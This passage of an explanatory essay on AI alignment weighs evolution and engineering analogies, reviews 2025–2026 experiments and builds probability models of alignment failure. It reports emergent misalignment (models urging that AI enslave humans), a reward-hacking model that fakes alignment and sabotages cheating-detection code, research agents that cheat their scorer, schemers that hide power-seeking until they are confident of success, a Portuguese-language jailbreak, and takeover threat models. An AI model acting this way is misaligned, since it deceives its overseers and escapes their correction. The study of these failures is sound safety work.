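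The example also gives some reason for hope, because the parents would still love their children after the treatment, even though that love no longer served genetic fitness. Developers would welcome a machine that cared about people as reliably, but they do not choose which stand-in training produces.

### Two ways to match the parts

The prediction depends on what each part of the biological story corresponds to in AI. Yudkowsky and Soares compare natural selection with training. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, compares the genome with the code that engineers write, so natural selection corresponds to the engineers. The table shows what the other parts correspond to in each version.

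| In biology | Original analogy | Lifetime version |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training | Engineers' design work |
| Reproductive success | Training signal | What the engineers want |
| Genome | The network's connection strengths | Code for the learning algorithm and reward |
| Innate rewards, such as pleasure in food | Part of what training produces | Training signal |
| A lifetime's learning | What the network picks up in use | Training |
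| An adult's desires | The network's aims | The network's aims |

In the original analogy, the training signal corresponds to reproductive success, which people care about only indirectly, so one would expect a trained network to care little about what its training measured. In the lifetime version, the signal corresponds to pleasure, pain and other innate rewards, which strongly influence what people come to want. Someone who grew up enjoying the company of dogs, for example, will probably want dogs around later.

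People's desires do not exactly match their innate rewards, though. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed someone they loved. The lifetime version of the analogy therefore predicts that machines will have aims that are related to the training signal but may conflict with it in a new situation. This version is also based on billions of cases instead of one, and psychologists can observe them as they happen.

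### Who designs the learner

Byrnes argues that the original analogy holds only if an automated search finds the intelligent program, the search does most of the design work, and the program can think and learn without further help from the search. He expects AGI to fail at least one of these conditions. People designed all the well-known learning algorithms themselves, just as they designed aeroplanes without an evolutionary search. He thinks search is best for programs that are complicated but take little computation to run, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on a few general principles and can occupy a supercomputer for weeks. If each candidate needed a year to learn, a search could test too few to design the algorithm, and the programmers would improve it themselves.

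One commenter cited a 2021 study by Co-Reyes and others in which an automated search found temporal-difference learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning. Byrnes replied that the search had only filled in one formula in a program that people had written. He calculated that the formula contained at most 104 bits, or 13 bytes, and the researchers had made sure the known method was among the options.

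Other commenters gave a better reply, which was that GPT-3 can often do a new task when its prompt includes a few examples, although no engineer wrote a procedure for learning from examples. Training produced that ability, much as natural selection produced brains that learn. Byrnes doubted that this kind of learning could go far enough, partly because GPT-3 could process only a limited amount of text at once. One commenter expected later models to handle longer and longer texts competently.

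The commenter has been right so far. The leading systems of 2026 can work for hours and figure out the rules of unfamiliar games while their connection strengths stay fixed. This weakens Byrnes's case against applying the original analogy to language models, but not to systems that engineers deliberately model on the brain. He did not offer the lifetime version as reassurance, and wrote that he had no idea which kind of system would be easier to make safe and expected very difficult alignment problems with both.

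### What natural selection could not reach

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to a different part of the analogy. Natural selection could change only the genome, and each brain then learned by itself. At a conservative two updates a second for 20 years, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates before selection next adjusts the genome slightly. Developers, by contrast, change a neural network's connection strengths directly throughout training. Pope thinks human desires diverged from genetic fitness because selection left each brain to learn alone for so long, that this result was easy to predict, and that no sensible developer would copy the arrangement.

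Selection also could not create a desire for genetic fitness, because nobody in the ancestral environment had the concept. Hubinger and colleagues had already noted this difference. Early humans could not discover DNA from what they saw and heard, so wanting to spread it would have required an innate theory of DNA. Language models do not face this obstacle, because they learn about human values from text.

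Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* adds that evolution could not select against a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed, while developers can penalise unwanted behaviour when it appears. But they can penalise only what they recognise as unwanted. Flattery went unpenalised because the people rating the answers liked it, and a system that understood its evaluators could deliberately exploit such gaps, as Alex does in Cotra's story.

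Pope also regards people who grow up in the modern world as new training runs in a new environment, rather than as a trained system after release, because each person learns afresh. This is only partly convincing, because many of the women who took the contraceptive pill when it went on sale in 1960 had grown up without it. Pope could answer that adults keep learning, but these women did not need new desires to want the pill. Having a new option was enough to let them act on their existing desires without reproducing.

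In the same post, Pope argues that if we understand why human abilities grew suddenly, and AI development lacks that cause, then evolution is irrelevant to forecasts of AI progress. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* answers that this standard would rule out most arguments from reference classes. That is a fair defence of base rates, but humans are a single case, so the argument about desires has to rest on a mechanism that evolution and AI training share.

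*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, suggests that training a model for a particular task is closer to breeding animals than to natural selection. Breeders have a purpose and look at the results. This comparison is more encouraging, since people who wanted friendly dogs largely got them. However, breeders select only for behaviour they can see, so they might easily keep a dog that steals food when nobody is watching.

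### How the path decides which analogy applies

The original analogy to human evolution fits best if developers evolve HLMI in a simulated world. Even then, they could inspect the creatures and change the criteria for selecting them, which no one did during human evolution.

The lifetime version fits brain-like AGI and LeCun's proposed machine, since both would learn from experience under rewards or costs written by engineers. Neither analogy is needed to predict what a brain emulation would want, because it would start with a particular person's desires. The argument may not apply to specialised systems like Drexler's services, since Hubinger and colleagues suggest that restricting each system to a narrow task makes internal planners less likely.

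Pretraining on human text fits neither version well, because no animal has grown up this way. It leaves the network able to write like a kind person, a cruel person or a villain in a novel. Part of the question for these systems is which of these characters will emerge from later training, and researchers can test that without appealing to evolution. In the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, a sceptic complains that she was promised empirical evidence and got an analogy she had been hearing for fifteen years. A good deal of the evidence she wanted has appeared since 2025.

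### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model about subjects unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never gave such answers.

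*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) stresses a control experiment by Betley's team. When the team presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code alone could not have caused it. The two sets of examples differed in what they implied about the assistant's intentions.

Betley's result supports Yudkowsky and Soares in one respect, since the model recommended slavery although nobody had trained it to. But the extra training seems to have strengthened a malicious character the model had already learned from text. That does not look much like a taste for sugar, a simple urge that selection built because it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce.

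The 2026 paper tested this explanation by changing a model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works. The researchers found a small set of activation patterns that existed before the extra training and were common to four unrelated subjects. Removing these patterns throughout training reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model that had received no harmful training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

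*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) examined four models and found that harmful training strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Adjusting a single feature could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, or return a misaligned model almost to normal. Training on human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on made-up instructions and responses based on the same content did. Examples of an assistant behaving badly apparently have more effect than documents about bad behaviour.

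In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations before narrow training could predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This suggests that the outcome depends heavily on what the model learned earlier. Natural selection did not start with a comparable set of learned characters.

Researchers still don't agree on an explanation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effect occurs across model families, sizes and training methods. It says researchers variously attribute the effect to a hidden character, the intent the data implies, or properties of the training process.

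*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced the effect, but found it considerably more brittle than earlier work had implied. A few good examples seemed to cure the models almost immediately, but differences in response length explained most of the apparent cure. After the researchers removed those differences, the models could again switch between misaligned and aligned behaviour. This is a reason not to treat every misaligned answer as a sign of a stable aim like the human taste for sugar, which a few good examples do not remove.

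### Misalignment from reward hacking

Betley's team chose the bad behaviour for the model to copy. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic ran an experiment closer to ordinary training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on some of Anthropic's real programming tasks, where cheating was possible.

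The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Safety training on ordinary chat questions made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved as an agent. Three remedies helped more: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated almost every time it could, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%.

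Inoculation prompting is the most informative of these results for the analogy. The model received the same reward for cheating whether or not it had permission, so if reward alone had determined its aims, a sentence of permission should have made little difference. The permission seems to have changed what cheating implied about the model's character, as the security course did in Betley's control.

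Later work makes the remedy look less complete. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that common remedies can leave a model misaligned only in certain contexts. According to the summary in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), mixing in good data, adding harmless training afterwards and inoculation prompting all hid the misalignment on general tests, but it remained on prompts that resembled the original training. A developer who ran only the general tests would think the misalignment was gone. As with the red doors, good behaviour in one setting does not establish what the system will do in another.

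### How much weight to give evolution now

For systems that start from human text, the experiments should now count for much more than the analogy to human evolution, because they involve the same kind of system, researchers can change one condition at a time, and others can repeat them. When predicting machines' aims, Pope once gave evolution about 4% of the weight and human learning about 60%. He later shifted much of the weight to results from machine learning.

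How much human evolution should change someone's estimate depends on how likely the analogy between evolution and machine training is to apply. Suppose someone initially sees a 30% chance that training will usually produce seriously unintended aims, and thinks the human case is twice as likely if it does than if it doesn't. If the analogy certainly applies, their estimate rises to 46%. If the analogy has only a 20% chance of applying, and the human case is uninformative when it doesn't, their estimate rises to 34%. Someone who expects HLMI to come from simulated evolution should therefore raise their estimate much more than someone who expects it to descend from today's language models.

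The experiments have not completely replaced the analogy, because they cannot yet test Yudkowsky and Soares's main worry. People's desires diverged most clearly from reproduction after technology gave them options their ancestors never had. A system far more capable than people might likewise satisfy its aims in ways that never came up in training. Researchers can test whether present models still behave as intended when given unfamiliar options, but they cannot offer options that only a much more capable system would think of.

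## Is making AI safe like making other machines safe?

Engineers have often built dangerous faults into machines by accident, and have usually learned to remove them. In 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, used a scale to describe how hard alignment might be. It runs from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP in between.

The steam engine stands for a problem that people can solve by trial and error. Inventors built an engine, saw what went wrong and improved the next one. Apollo stands for a large organised effort on problems that engineers broadly knew how to approach. It employed about 400,000 people at its peak. P versus NP is the mathematical question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. It has been open since 1971, and more money would not guarantee an answer.

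Olah spread his probability over the scale because he did not see how anyone could be confident in one particular picture of AI and its dangers. He sees safety research as starting at the easy end of the scale, with each advance making a good outcome likely in somewhat harder cases. Someone who gives 30% to the steam engine or easier, 50% to Apollo and 20% to anything harder should give ordinary debugging only a 30% chance of being enough.

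Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, applies the scale to current work in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. If developers only have to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect, he thinks the problem is no harder than the steam engine and expects them to solve it. But he considers the Apollo level still very possible, because little of the evidence so far counts against it.

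*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* replies that even the steam engine level of difficulty could be fatal. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam vehicle in 1769. No earlier steam machine had needed brakes. Cugnot's vehicle had none, and he allegedly drove it into a wall. Building a safe steam vehicle on the first attempt would have required thinking of brakes before anyone had seen the need for them.

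Several commenters thought this misread the scale. One took Olah's marks to measure total effort of any kind. On that reading, a problem that allows only one attempt is harder, so it sits further along the scale. People can therefore use the scale to show how hard they think alignment is, but their reasons have to come from how people made particular machines safe.

### Boilers and aircraft

Between 1816 and 1848, about 230 boiler explosions on American steamboats killed more than 2,500 people. At first nobody was sure why boilers exploded. One theory held that overheated water broke down into hydrogen, which then caught fire. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used federal money to test such theories and refuted the hydrogen theory. Congress passed an effective inspection law for steamboats in 1852, but factory boilers went on exploding. In 1905 a boiler at a shoe factory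 in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state soon wrote rules for boilers, and American mechanical engineers issued a national code in 1914. Explosions became rare over the following decades, even though boilers ran at higher pressures.

Aviation followed the same pattern, but with better investigators. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air within three months of each other, killing 56 people. Investigators put another Comet's fuselage in a tank and pumped water in and out to imitate the pressure changes of repeated flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the metal cracked at the corner of a window. Manufacturers everywhere could then design against the fault.

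Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from one death per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–22, halving about every nine years. Airlines and manufacturers achieved this by removing one cause of accidents after another, and most of those causes were discovered because something had gone wrong.

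The method works only if enough people survive the failures to learn from them. It also helps that a fuselage can't change its behavior to pass an inspection, so one that cracks in the air will also crack in the test tank.

### Reactors

Nuclear engineers could not rely on accidents to the same extent, because a single one can make a region uninhabitable. They also have less time to react. As in Fermi's pile, power rises when the neutron multiplication factor, k, is above 1. If all the neutrons emerged at once, each generation would last about a ten-thousandth of a second, and a k of 1.001 would multiply the power by 22,000 in one second. But about 0.7% of the neutrons from uranium emerge seconds later. These delayed neutrons lengthen the average generation to about a tenth of a second, so the same k raises the power by only 1% a second.

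Once k passes about 1.007, the reaction no longer needs the late neutrons, and power can surge before anyone responds. At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators lowered the control rods to shut the reactor down, but a design flaw made the rods speed the reaction up at first.

The overall record is better than Chernobyl suggests. Commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, with three major accidents. Engineers achieved this largely by calculation, since they can measure k and know how far it is from the danger point. AI developers have no comparable quantity to measure, so they cannot say how much more capable a model would have to become before their safeguards stopped working.

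### Computer security

A program can work well for years despite a serious flaw. Suppose one input in a million makes it fail. If a thousand people each use it once a day, the flaw will show up about once every three years. An attacker who can try a million inputs overnight will probably find it that night. Security engineers therefore cannot judge a system by how it performs in normal use, and they have to assume that someone is looking for its worst case.

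*AI safety mindset* argues that AI safety needs much the same habit of thought, because a system smarter than its designers may find solutions they did not foresee. Even without malice, a planner like LeCun's could find the mistakes in its guardrails, as an attacker would, by searching for the best-rated plan.

Language models already have this problem with human attackers. According to a passage from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quoted in a discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, companies used English to train early chatbots to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, and in 2024 users found that asking in Portuguese helped them get around the training. But companies could fix faults like this one. Most computer security failures are similar, in that people lose money or data and then someone issues a fix.

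### The argument from a single attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI combines the worst features of several fields. Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that they compare alignment with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. The table compares their view of superintelligence with the other cases.

| Machine | How people find faults | What one failure can cost | Is there an adversary? |
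|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers | Explosions, then inspection | Dozens or hundreds of lives | No |
| Aircraft | Crashes, near misses and tests | Hundreds of lives | Rarely |
| Nuclear reactors | Calculation, tests and a few accidents | The use of a whole region | Rarely |
| Computer networks | Attacks and deliberate searches | Usually money or data | Yes |
| Superintelligence (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Tests on weaker systems | Everyone's life | The system itself |

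The comparison with space probes is about testing, since engineers can only approximate a Martian landing on Earth. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which has the same title as the book, gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Most likely, the software registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres up. A software update would have fixed this, but it could not be sent once the lander was lost.

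Yudkowsky and Soares set out the full argument in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book. Developers have to align an AI system before it can kill everyone or resist correction, and the alignment has to hold once it can. Developers can test only beforehand. The most important difference between the two conditions is that the system sees a realistic chance of taking control only in the later one.

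Yudkowsky and Soares compare trusting a powerful AI system because it behaved well when it was weak to making a colleague, Bob, dictator of a country after a trial as mock dictator of a town. Bob's good behaviour in the trial would prove little, because the townspeople could still beat him up and deny him the job. Developers could try to trick a weak AI system into thinking it had a real opportunity to seize power, and train it not to take it. But this would only show how a system behaves when it is easy enough to fool. A good theory of how such systems think could help developers predict what a system would do with real power, and engineers with strong theories sometimes succeed at the first attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI research has nothing close to such a theory.

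They add that even extensive successful testing can mislead. Newton's mechanics gave accurate predictions in many fields, and a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit was one of the few signs that it would fail at very high speeds. A regulator would have been right to refuse to approve a near-light-speed voyage because of that discrepancy, even though the refusal would have seemed absurd.

### Whether weaker systems give enough practice

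Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, objects that the claim that developers get only one attempt depends on a sudden takeoff, which the book hardly defends. If AI improves steadily, she argues, they will have more than one chance. Yudkowsky denied that his argument depends on speed. In a later exchange under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier withdrew her strongest wording but still thought the book's argument needed a radical break between the first dangerous system and its predecessors. Kraus also finds no explanation for a clean break between systems weak enough to study safely and the first one that could take over.

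Collier also doubts that there is a particular level of intelligence at which a system can take over the world. Success would depend on slow physical work, such as biological experiments, and on what people and other AI systems did to stop it. So there might be a long period in which AI systems exceeded human experts but could not defeat humanity. A system in that period might try to take over anyway, perhaps because it expected a more capable successor to replace it, and its failure would warn everyone else.

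*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* applies the same reasoning to Bob. In practice, a series of Bobs will work as interns, then as managers, then as mayors. The disaster would come without warning only if all of them hid their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The post argues that people will more likely get many chances and miss them all. It also criticizes the book for describing accidents in reactors and spacecraft without mentioning the reactors that worked or the spacecraft that came back.

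One commenter on the post answers that gradual progress does not remove the gap. However many steps there are, at some point people can no longer observe failures and learn from them, and the methods developed before that point have to work after it.

The disagreement is mostly about whether a hidden fault would show up early. Suppose a model family has a tendency to seek power, and each generation has a 30% chance of revealing it in a minor incident. The chance that it stays hidden through five generations is 0.7^5, or 17%, so five clean generations would be fairly reassuring. But if the systems act on the tendency only when they are confident of success, the chance of a minor incident is close to zero, and five clean generations are almost no evidence that the tendency is absent. Another commenter describes a mixed case, in which developers can catch weak schemers but not strong ones. Developers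 would have to study the weak schemers and hope that what they learned also applied to the strong ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that alignment must eventually hold in conditions nobody has tested, and that steady progress alone does not change this. But this makes failure possible, not certain, as the philosopher William MacAskill points out in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If the claim is that present research is insufficient rather than irrelevant, he asks how anyone can be so confident of it, especially when researchers may soon have help from AI systems nearly as capable as themselves. A reader asked in return how anyone could be confident that the research is sufficient. Neither question has a good answer yet, which supports Olah's practice of spreading probability across several levels of difficulty.

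### Which analogy fits 2026

The response to the Hugging Face incident somewhat resembled the aviation industry's response to accidents. Outside investigators published their findings, and OpenAI changed its safeguards. However, aviation accident investigators usually work for a public body and do not need the manufacturer's permission, while OpenAI commissioned the outside analysis of its own agents. The harm also reached another company during a test that was supposed to be isolated, whereas testing a fuselage in a tank would not normally damage anything outside the test site.

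Computer security is a closer analogy for how the fault appeared, since the agents kept finding new gaps, as attackers do. The reactor analogy fits less well because people had weeks to stop the problem. They missed the warnings, the kind of mistake that steam engineers and airlines have also made.

Aviation took half a century to build its safety record, and AI developers may not have that long. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* surveys the field's recent progress and concludes that alignment will very likely not be solved in time. In the discussion under the non-review, a critic proposes a test that requires no theory of superintelligence. Before building more capable systems, developers should show that present ones almost never lie in their reasoning, delete people's code or answer requests they should refuse. The critic sees no reason to trust alignment methods on harder cases while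 they still fail on easy ones.

### Automated alignment researchers

Having AI systems do the research is one way to finish sooner. Kraus considers this perhaps the most important reason for optimism. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system able to solve alignment would be too capable to trust, and that people could not tell its good proposals from its bad ones.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested a limited version of the idea. They chose ten known faults, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small language model. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a short paper describing a method, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A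 separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

The score on each test was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that a method closed, so raising a model from 60% to 80% counted as half. The program took the geometric mean over three to five tests, so a method that did not improve the model on every test scored zero. It also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Other AI systems checked that the agents had not copied answers from a stronger model or trained on the tests.

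For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further checks mostly still worked in longer simulated conversations, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the improvements were often partial. In two runs on sycophancy, the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. When the agents optimised for just one test, the improvement did not carry over to others.

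Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human method for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

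In an early trial closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, the unfinished model reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. AI companies would need each model to help align the next in this way, but the score covered only the same ten faults.

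A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating, and a fuller review confirmed them. In 26 cases an agent had resubmitted the same model hoping for a lucky score, and in eight it had tried to mislead the program that approved proposals. None of these attempts became a reported result. However, the count includes only the cheating that the monitor noticed, and Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

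These results are encouraging evidence for the easy end of Olah's scale. They suggest that once people have described a fault and built good tests for it, AI systems can find a partial cure quickly and cheaply, at about $4 an hour for each agent. A boiler inspector who knows what causes explosions is in a similar position. The study is much weaker evidence against the Apollo level, because its agents could work only on faults that someone had already identified. It also does not answer Yudkowsky and Soares's objection about judging proposals, because it used tests chosen in advance to judge them. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements survive a long period of further reinforcement learning, which is where some of the worst behaviour of 2026 arose.

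### How the path changes the analogy

Aviation is the best guide if HLMI comes from scaling up present methods, because each system will resemble the one before it and engineers can apply what they have already learned. The non-review acknowledges that its argument depends on this assumption. It says that if superintelligence needs a completely different approach, we would probably learn less from current models, but superintelligence would probably also take longer to arrive, and current development would be less dangerous.

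That wait would help only if researchers could study the new method while it was still weak. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like algorithm could go from its first impressive version to superintelligence within two years, its builders would be more like space probe engineers, with little time for testing and little chance of repair. On any path, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development would make the reactor analogy more apt, because faults could grow faster than people could respond.

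Learning from accidents would work best with Drexler's specialised services, because a fault in one service should do limited harm. Security would still matter, but the attackers would mostly be people. An emulated brain might be an adversary with human motives, which people at least have long experience of judging.

The estimated chance that a safety method will fail can depend heavily on how the first dangerous AI system is expected to arise. Suppose a method has worked on every system so far. Someone might give it a 10% chance of failing on the first dangerous system if that system is a larger version of its predecessors, and a 50% chance if it works in a new way. If they think there is a 70% probability that scaling leads to the first dangerous system, their overall estimate of the chance of failure is 22%. If they think that probability is 30%, the estimate is 38%.

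## How the assumptions combine into a probability of alignment failure

Estimating the chance of alignment failure requires combining judgements about analogies, paths, timing and engineering, and most people do this by intuition. MTAIR makes the steps explicit, but its team published it without expert estimates, so any worked example has to use invented numbers.

### How much an analogy should count

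MTAIR uses a naive Bayes classifier to separate the truth of a claim, such as that the human cortex is uniform, from its relevance to machines. Here, this standard statistical method weighs the evidence on whether marginal intelligence improvements near human level are easy or hard.

For each claim, the user of the model supplies the probability that it is true, the probability that it would be true if improvements were easy, and the probability that it would be true if they were hard. The gap between the last two represents the claim's relevance. If they are equal, the claim does not affect the result, however certain it is.

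Take someone who starts at even odds and thinks a claim would be true in 60% of the worlds where improvements are easy and 40% of the worlds where they are hard. If the claim is true, the probability that improvements are easy is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4), or 60%. If it is false, the probability is 40%. A person who is 80% sure of the claim should average the two results:

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%

A fairly well-supported claim therefore moves the estimate by six percentage points, and proving it would add only four more. The claim's relevance has a larger effect. If the claim would be true in 90% of easy worlds and 10% of hard ones, the same 80% belief gives an estimate of 74%. Relevance is the most important input but also the hardest to check, because nobody can measure it by counting worlds.

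The effect on the final risk is even smaller. In the earlier example of developers who may run out of time to correct a system, an increase from 50% to 56% raises the overall chance only from 25% to 27%.

Analogies have more influence when several agree. Five claims like the one above, all known to be true, multiply the odds by 1.5 five times, which gives 7.6 to 1, or 88%. If the person is only 80% sure of each, the result is about 75%. Both figures assume that the claims are independent of each other once we know whether improvements are easy, which is why the method is called "naive". If the five claims all restate one piece of evidence, the result is only 60%.

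The result also depends on who compiles the list. Robin Hanson, for instance, has argued that if machine learning advanced through a few great insights, a few papers would collect an unusually large share of the citations. If citations are spread about as widely as in other fields, that is some evidence that improvements are hard. Adding one such claim, as relevant as the others but pointing the opposite way, lowers the result from 88% to 84%.

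The relevance of the evidence can also depend on the path to HLMI. Someone who expects HLMI to be a larger version of today's systems should treat the ease of improving those systems as direct evidence. Someone who thinks an insight is missing might see today's systems as a dead end and still expect easy improvements once the insight is found. MTAIR uses the classifier's result to estimate which paths are likely, but a user may need an opinion about paths before judging how relevant the evidence is.

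### Adding up the paths

If HLMI arrives, the chance of alignment failure is a weighted average. For each path, one multiplies the chance that it comes first by the chance of failure on that path, and adds the results. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Path | Chance that it comes first | Chance of alignment failure | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled-up current methods | 60% | 20% | 12% |
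| A new method, perhaps brain-like | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Whole brain emulation | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Total | 100% | | 28% |

The new method contributes more risk than scaling does, even though it is half as likely to come first. So someone who thinks a path is improbable may still have good reason to study its dangers.

Swapping the chances that scaling and the new method come first raises the total chance of failure from 28% to 37%. Setting the chance of failure under scaling to 5% lowers the total to 19%, and setting it to 50% raises the total to 46%. With these numbers, two people who agree on scaling but disagree about how hard it makes alignment will differ more on the total than two people who disagree about which path comes first.

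That comparison does not hold in general. The effect of changing a path's chance of coming first depends on how much the paths' failure chances differ. If the new method had a 95% chance of failure, the same swap would raise the total from about 42% to 64%. If every path had the same chance of failure, the swap would not change the total. The total cannot be lower than the failure chance of the safest path or higher than that of the most dangerous one, so a disagreement between estimates of 1% and 90% cannot be only about which path comes first unless at least one path has a failure chance of 1% or less and another has a failure chance of 90% or more.

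The simple sum can also be wrong when the same crux affects both columns. Suppose improvements are equally likely to be easy or hard. If they are easy, the new method has a 50% chance of coming first and a 70% chance of failure. If they are hard, it has a 10% chance of coming first and a 30% chance of failure. The averages are still 30% and 50%, as in the table, but the new method now contributes 19 percentage points instead of 15, which raises the total to 32%. Multiplying the averages gives too low a figure because the new method is more likely to fail in the same case where it is more likely to come first.

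The sum is also limited to the first path to succeed. Emulated people, for example, might be safe themselves but later build something unsafe.

### What has to go wrong

In MTAIR, HLMI ends up misaligned if it arises, nobody has aligned it beforehand, and nobody can correct it afterwards. The failure chances in the table combine the last two conditions. For scaling, the 20% could be the product of a 50% chance that developers have not aligned the system before it arrives and a 40% chance that they then fail to correct it. If a faster takeoff raised the 40% to 80%, the chance of failure on this path would double.

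Correction can work in two ways. First, people can notice dangerous behaviour and fix it, which is easier if the system is corrigible, meaning that it lets people change it or shut it down. If it is not corrigible, success depends on whether it hides its behaviour and how quickly its abilities grow. Second, systems close to HLMI can advance safety research more than they advance capabilities. MTAIR considers this more likely if early HLMI consists of emulated people or systems trained to imitate people, so the path to HLMI affects the chance of correction as well as the chance of alignment beforehand.

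The dates behind these conditions are subject to two opposite biases, which matter because the risk looks higher when the dates are earlier. If three paths would all succeed in 2050, and a forecaster's estimate for each is equally likely to be ten years too early or ten years too late, there is a seven in eight chance that at least one estimate is too early. On average, the earliest of the three is then about seven and a half years too early. If a single path instead needs three components, all of which will be ready in 2050, the latest of the three estimates is on average seven and a half years too late.

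These errors arise only when the spread comes from the forecaster's mistakes. If the paths really could succeed at different times, the earliest one determines the date. MTAIR takes the latest component within each path and then the earliest path, so the biases partly offset each other.

Requiring every condition can bias a probability too. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to show which combinations of events could cause an accident. Their tree has six conditions, and a catastrophe requires all of them:

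- Superintelligence can result from an AI system that repeatedly improves itself.
- People build such a system.
- Containment fails.
- Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on them.

Barrett and Baum left out probabilities because many of the inputs are so uncertain. Giving each of the six conditions a probability of 80% and multiplying yields 26%, while 50% for each yields 1.6%. But multiplying is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have occurred. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is so hard that containment and safe goals both fail, and a 50% chance that it is easy enough for both to succeed. Each has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying gives 25%, but the chance that both fail is 50%.

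Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for the mistake of listing many steps, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying them to get a reassuringly small number. The opposite mistake is to keep adding ways things could go wrong without checking whether they overlap.

### What published estimates measure

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It carried out the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports how a panel of AI experts answered in May and June 2026. An earlier study by the institute, published in Risk Analysis as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), brought sceptical and worried forecasters together. *Prioritization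 of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts answered the same questions over three rounds. The table compares these results with Joe Carlsmith's estimate.

| Estimate | Outcome | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Extinction, or disempowerment as permanent and severe | No limit | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | AI causes more than 10% of people to die within five years | By 2100 | Median 2% |
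| Expert panel, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | The same | By 2100 | Median 10% |
| Worried forecasters | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | By 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical forecasters | The same | By 2100 | 0.12% |
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | About 5%, later over 10% |
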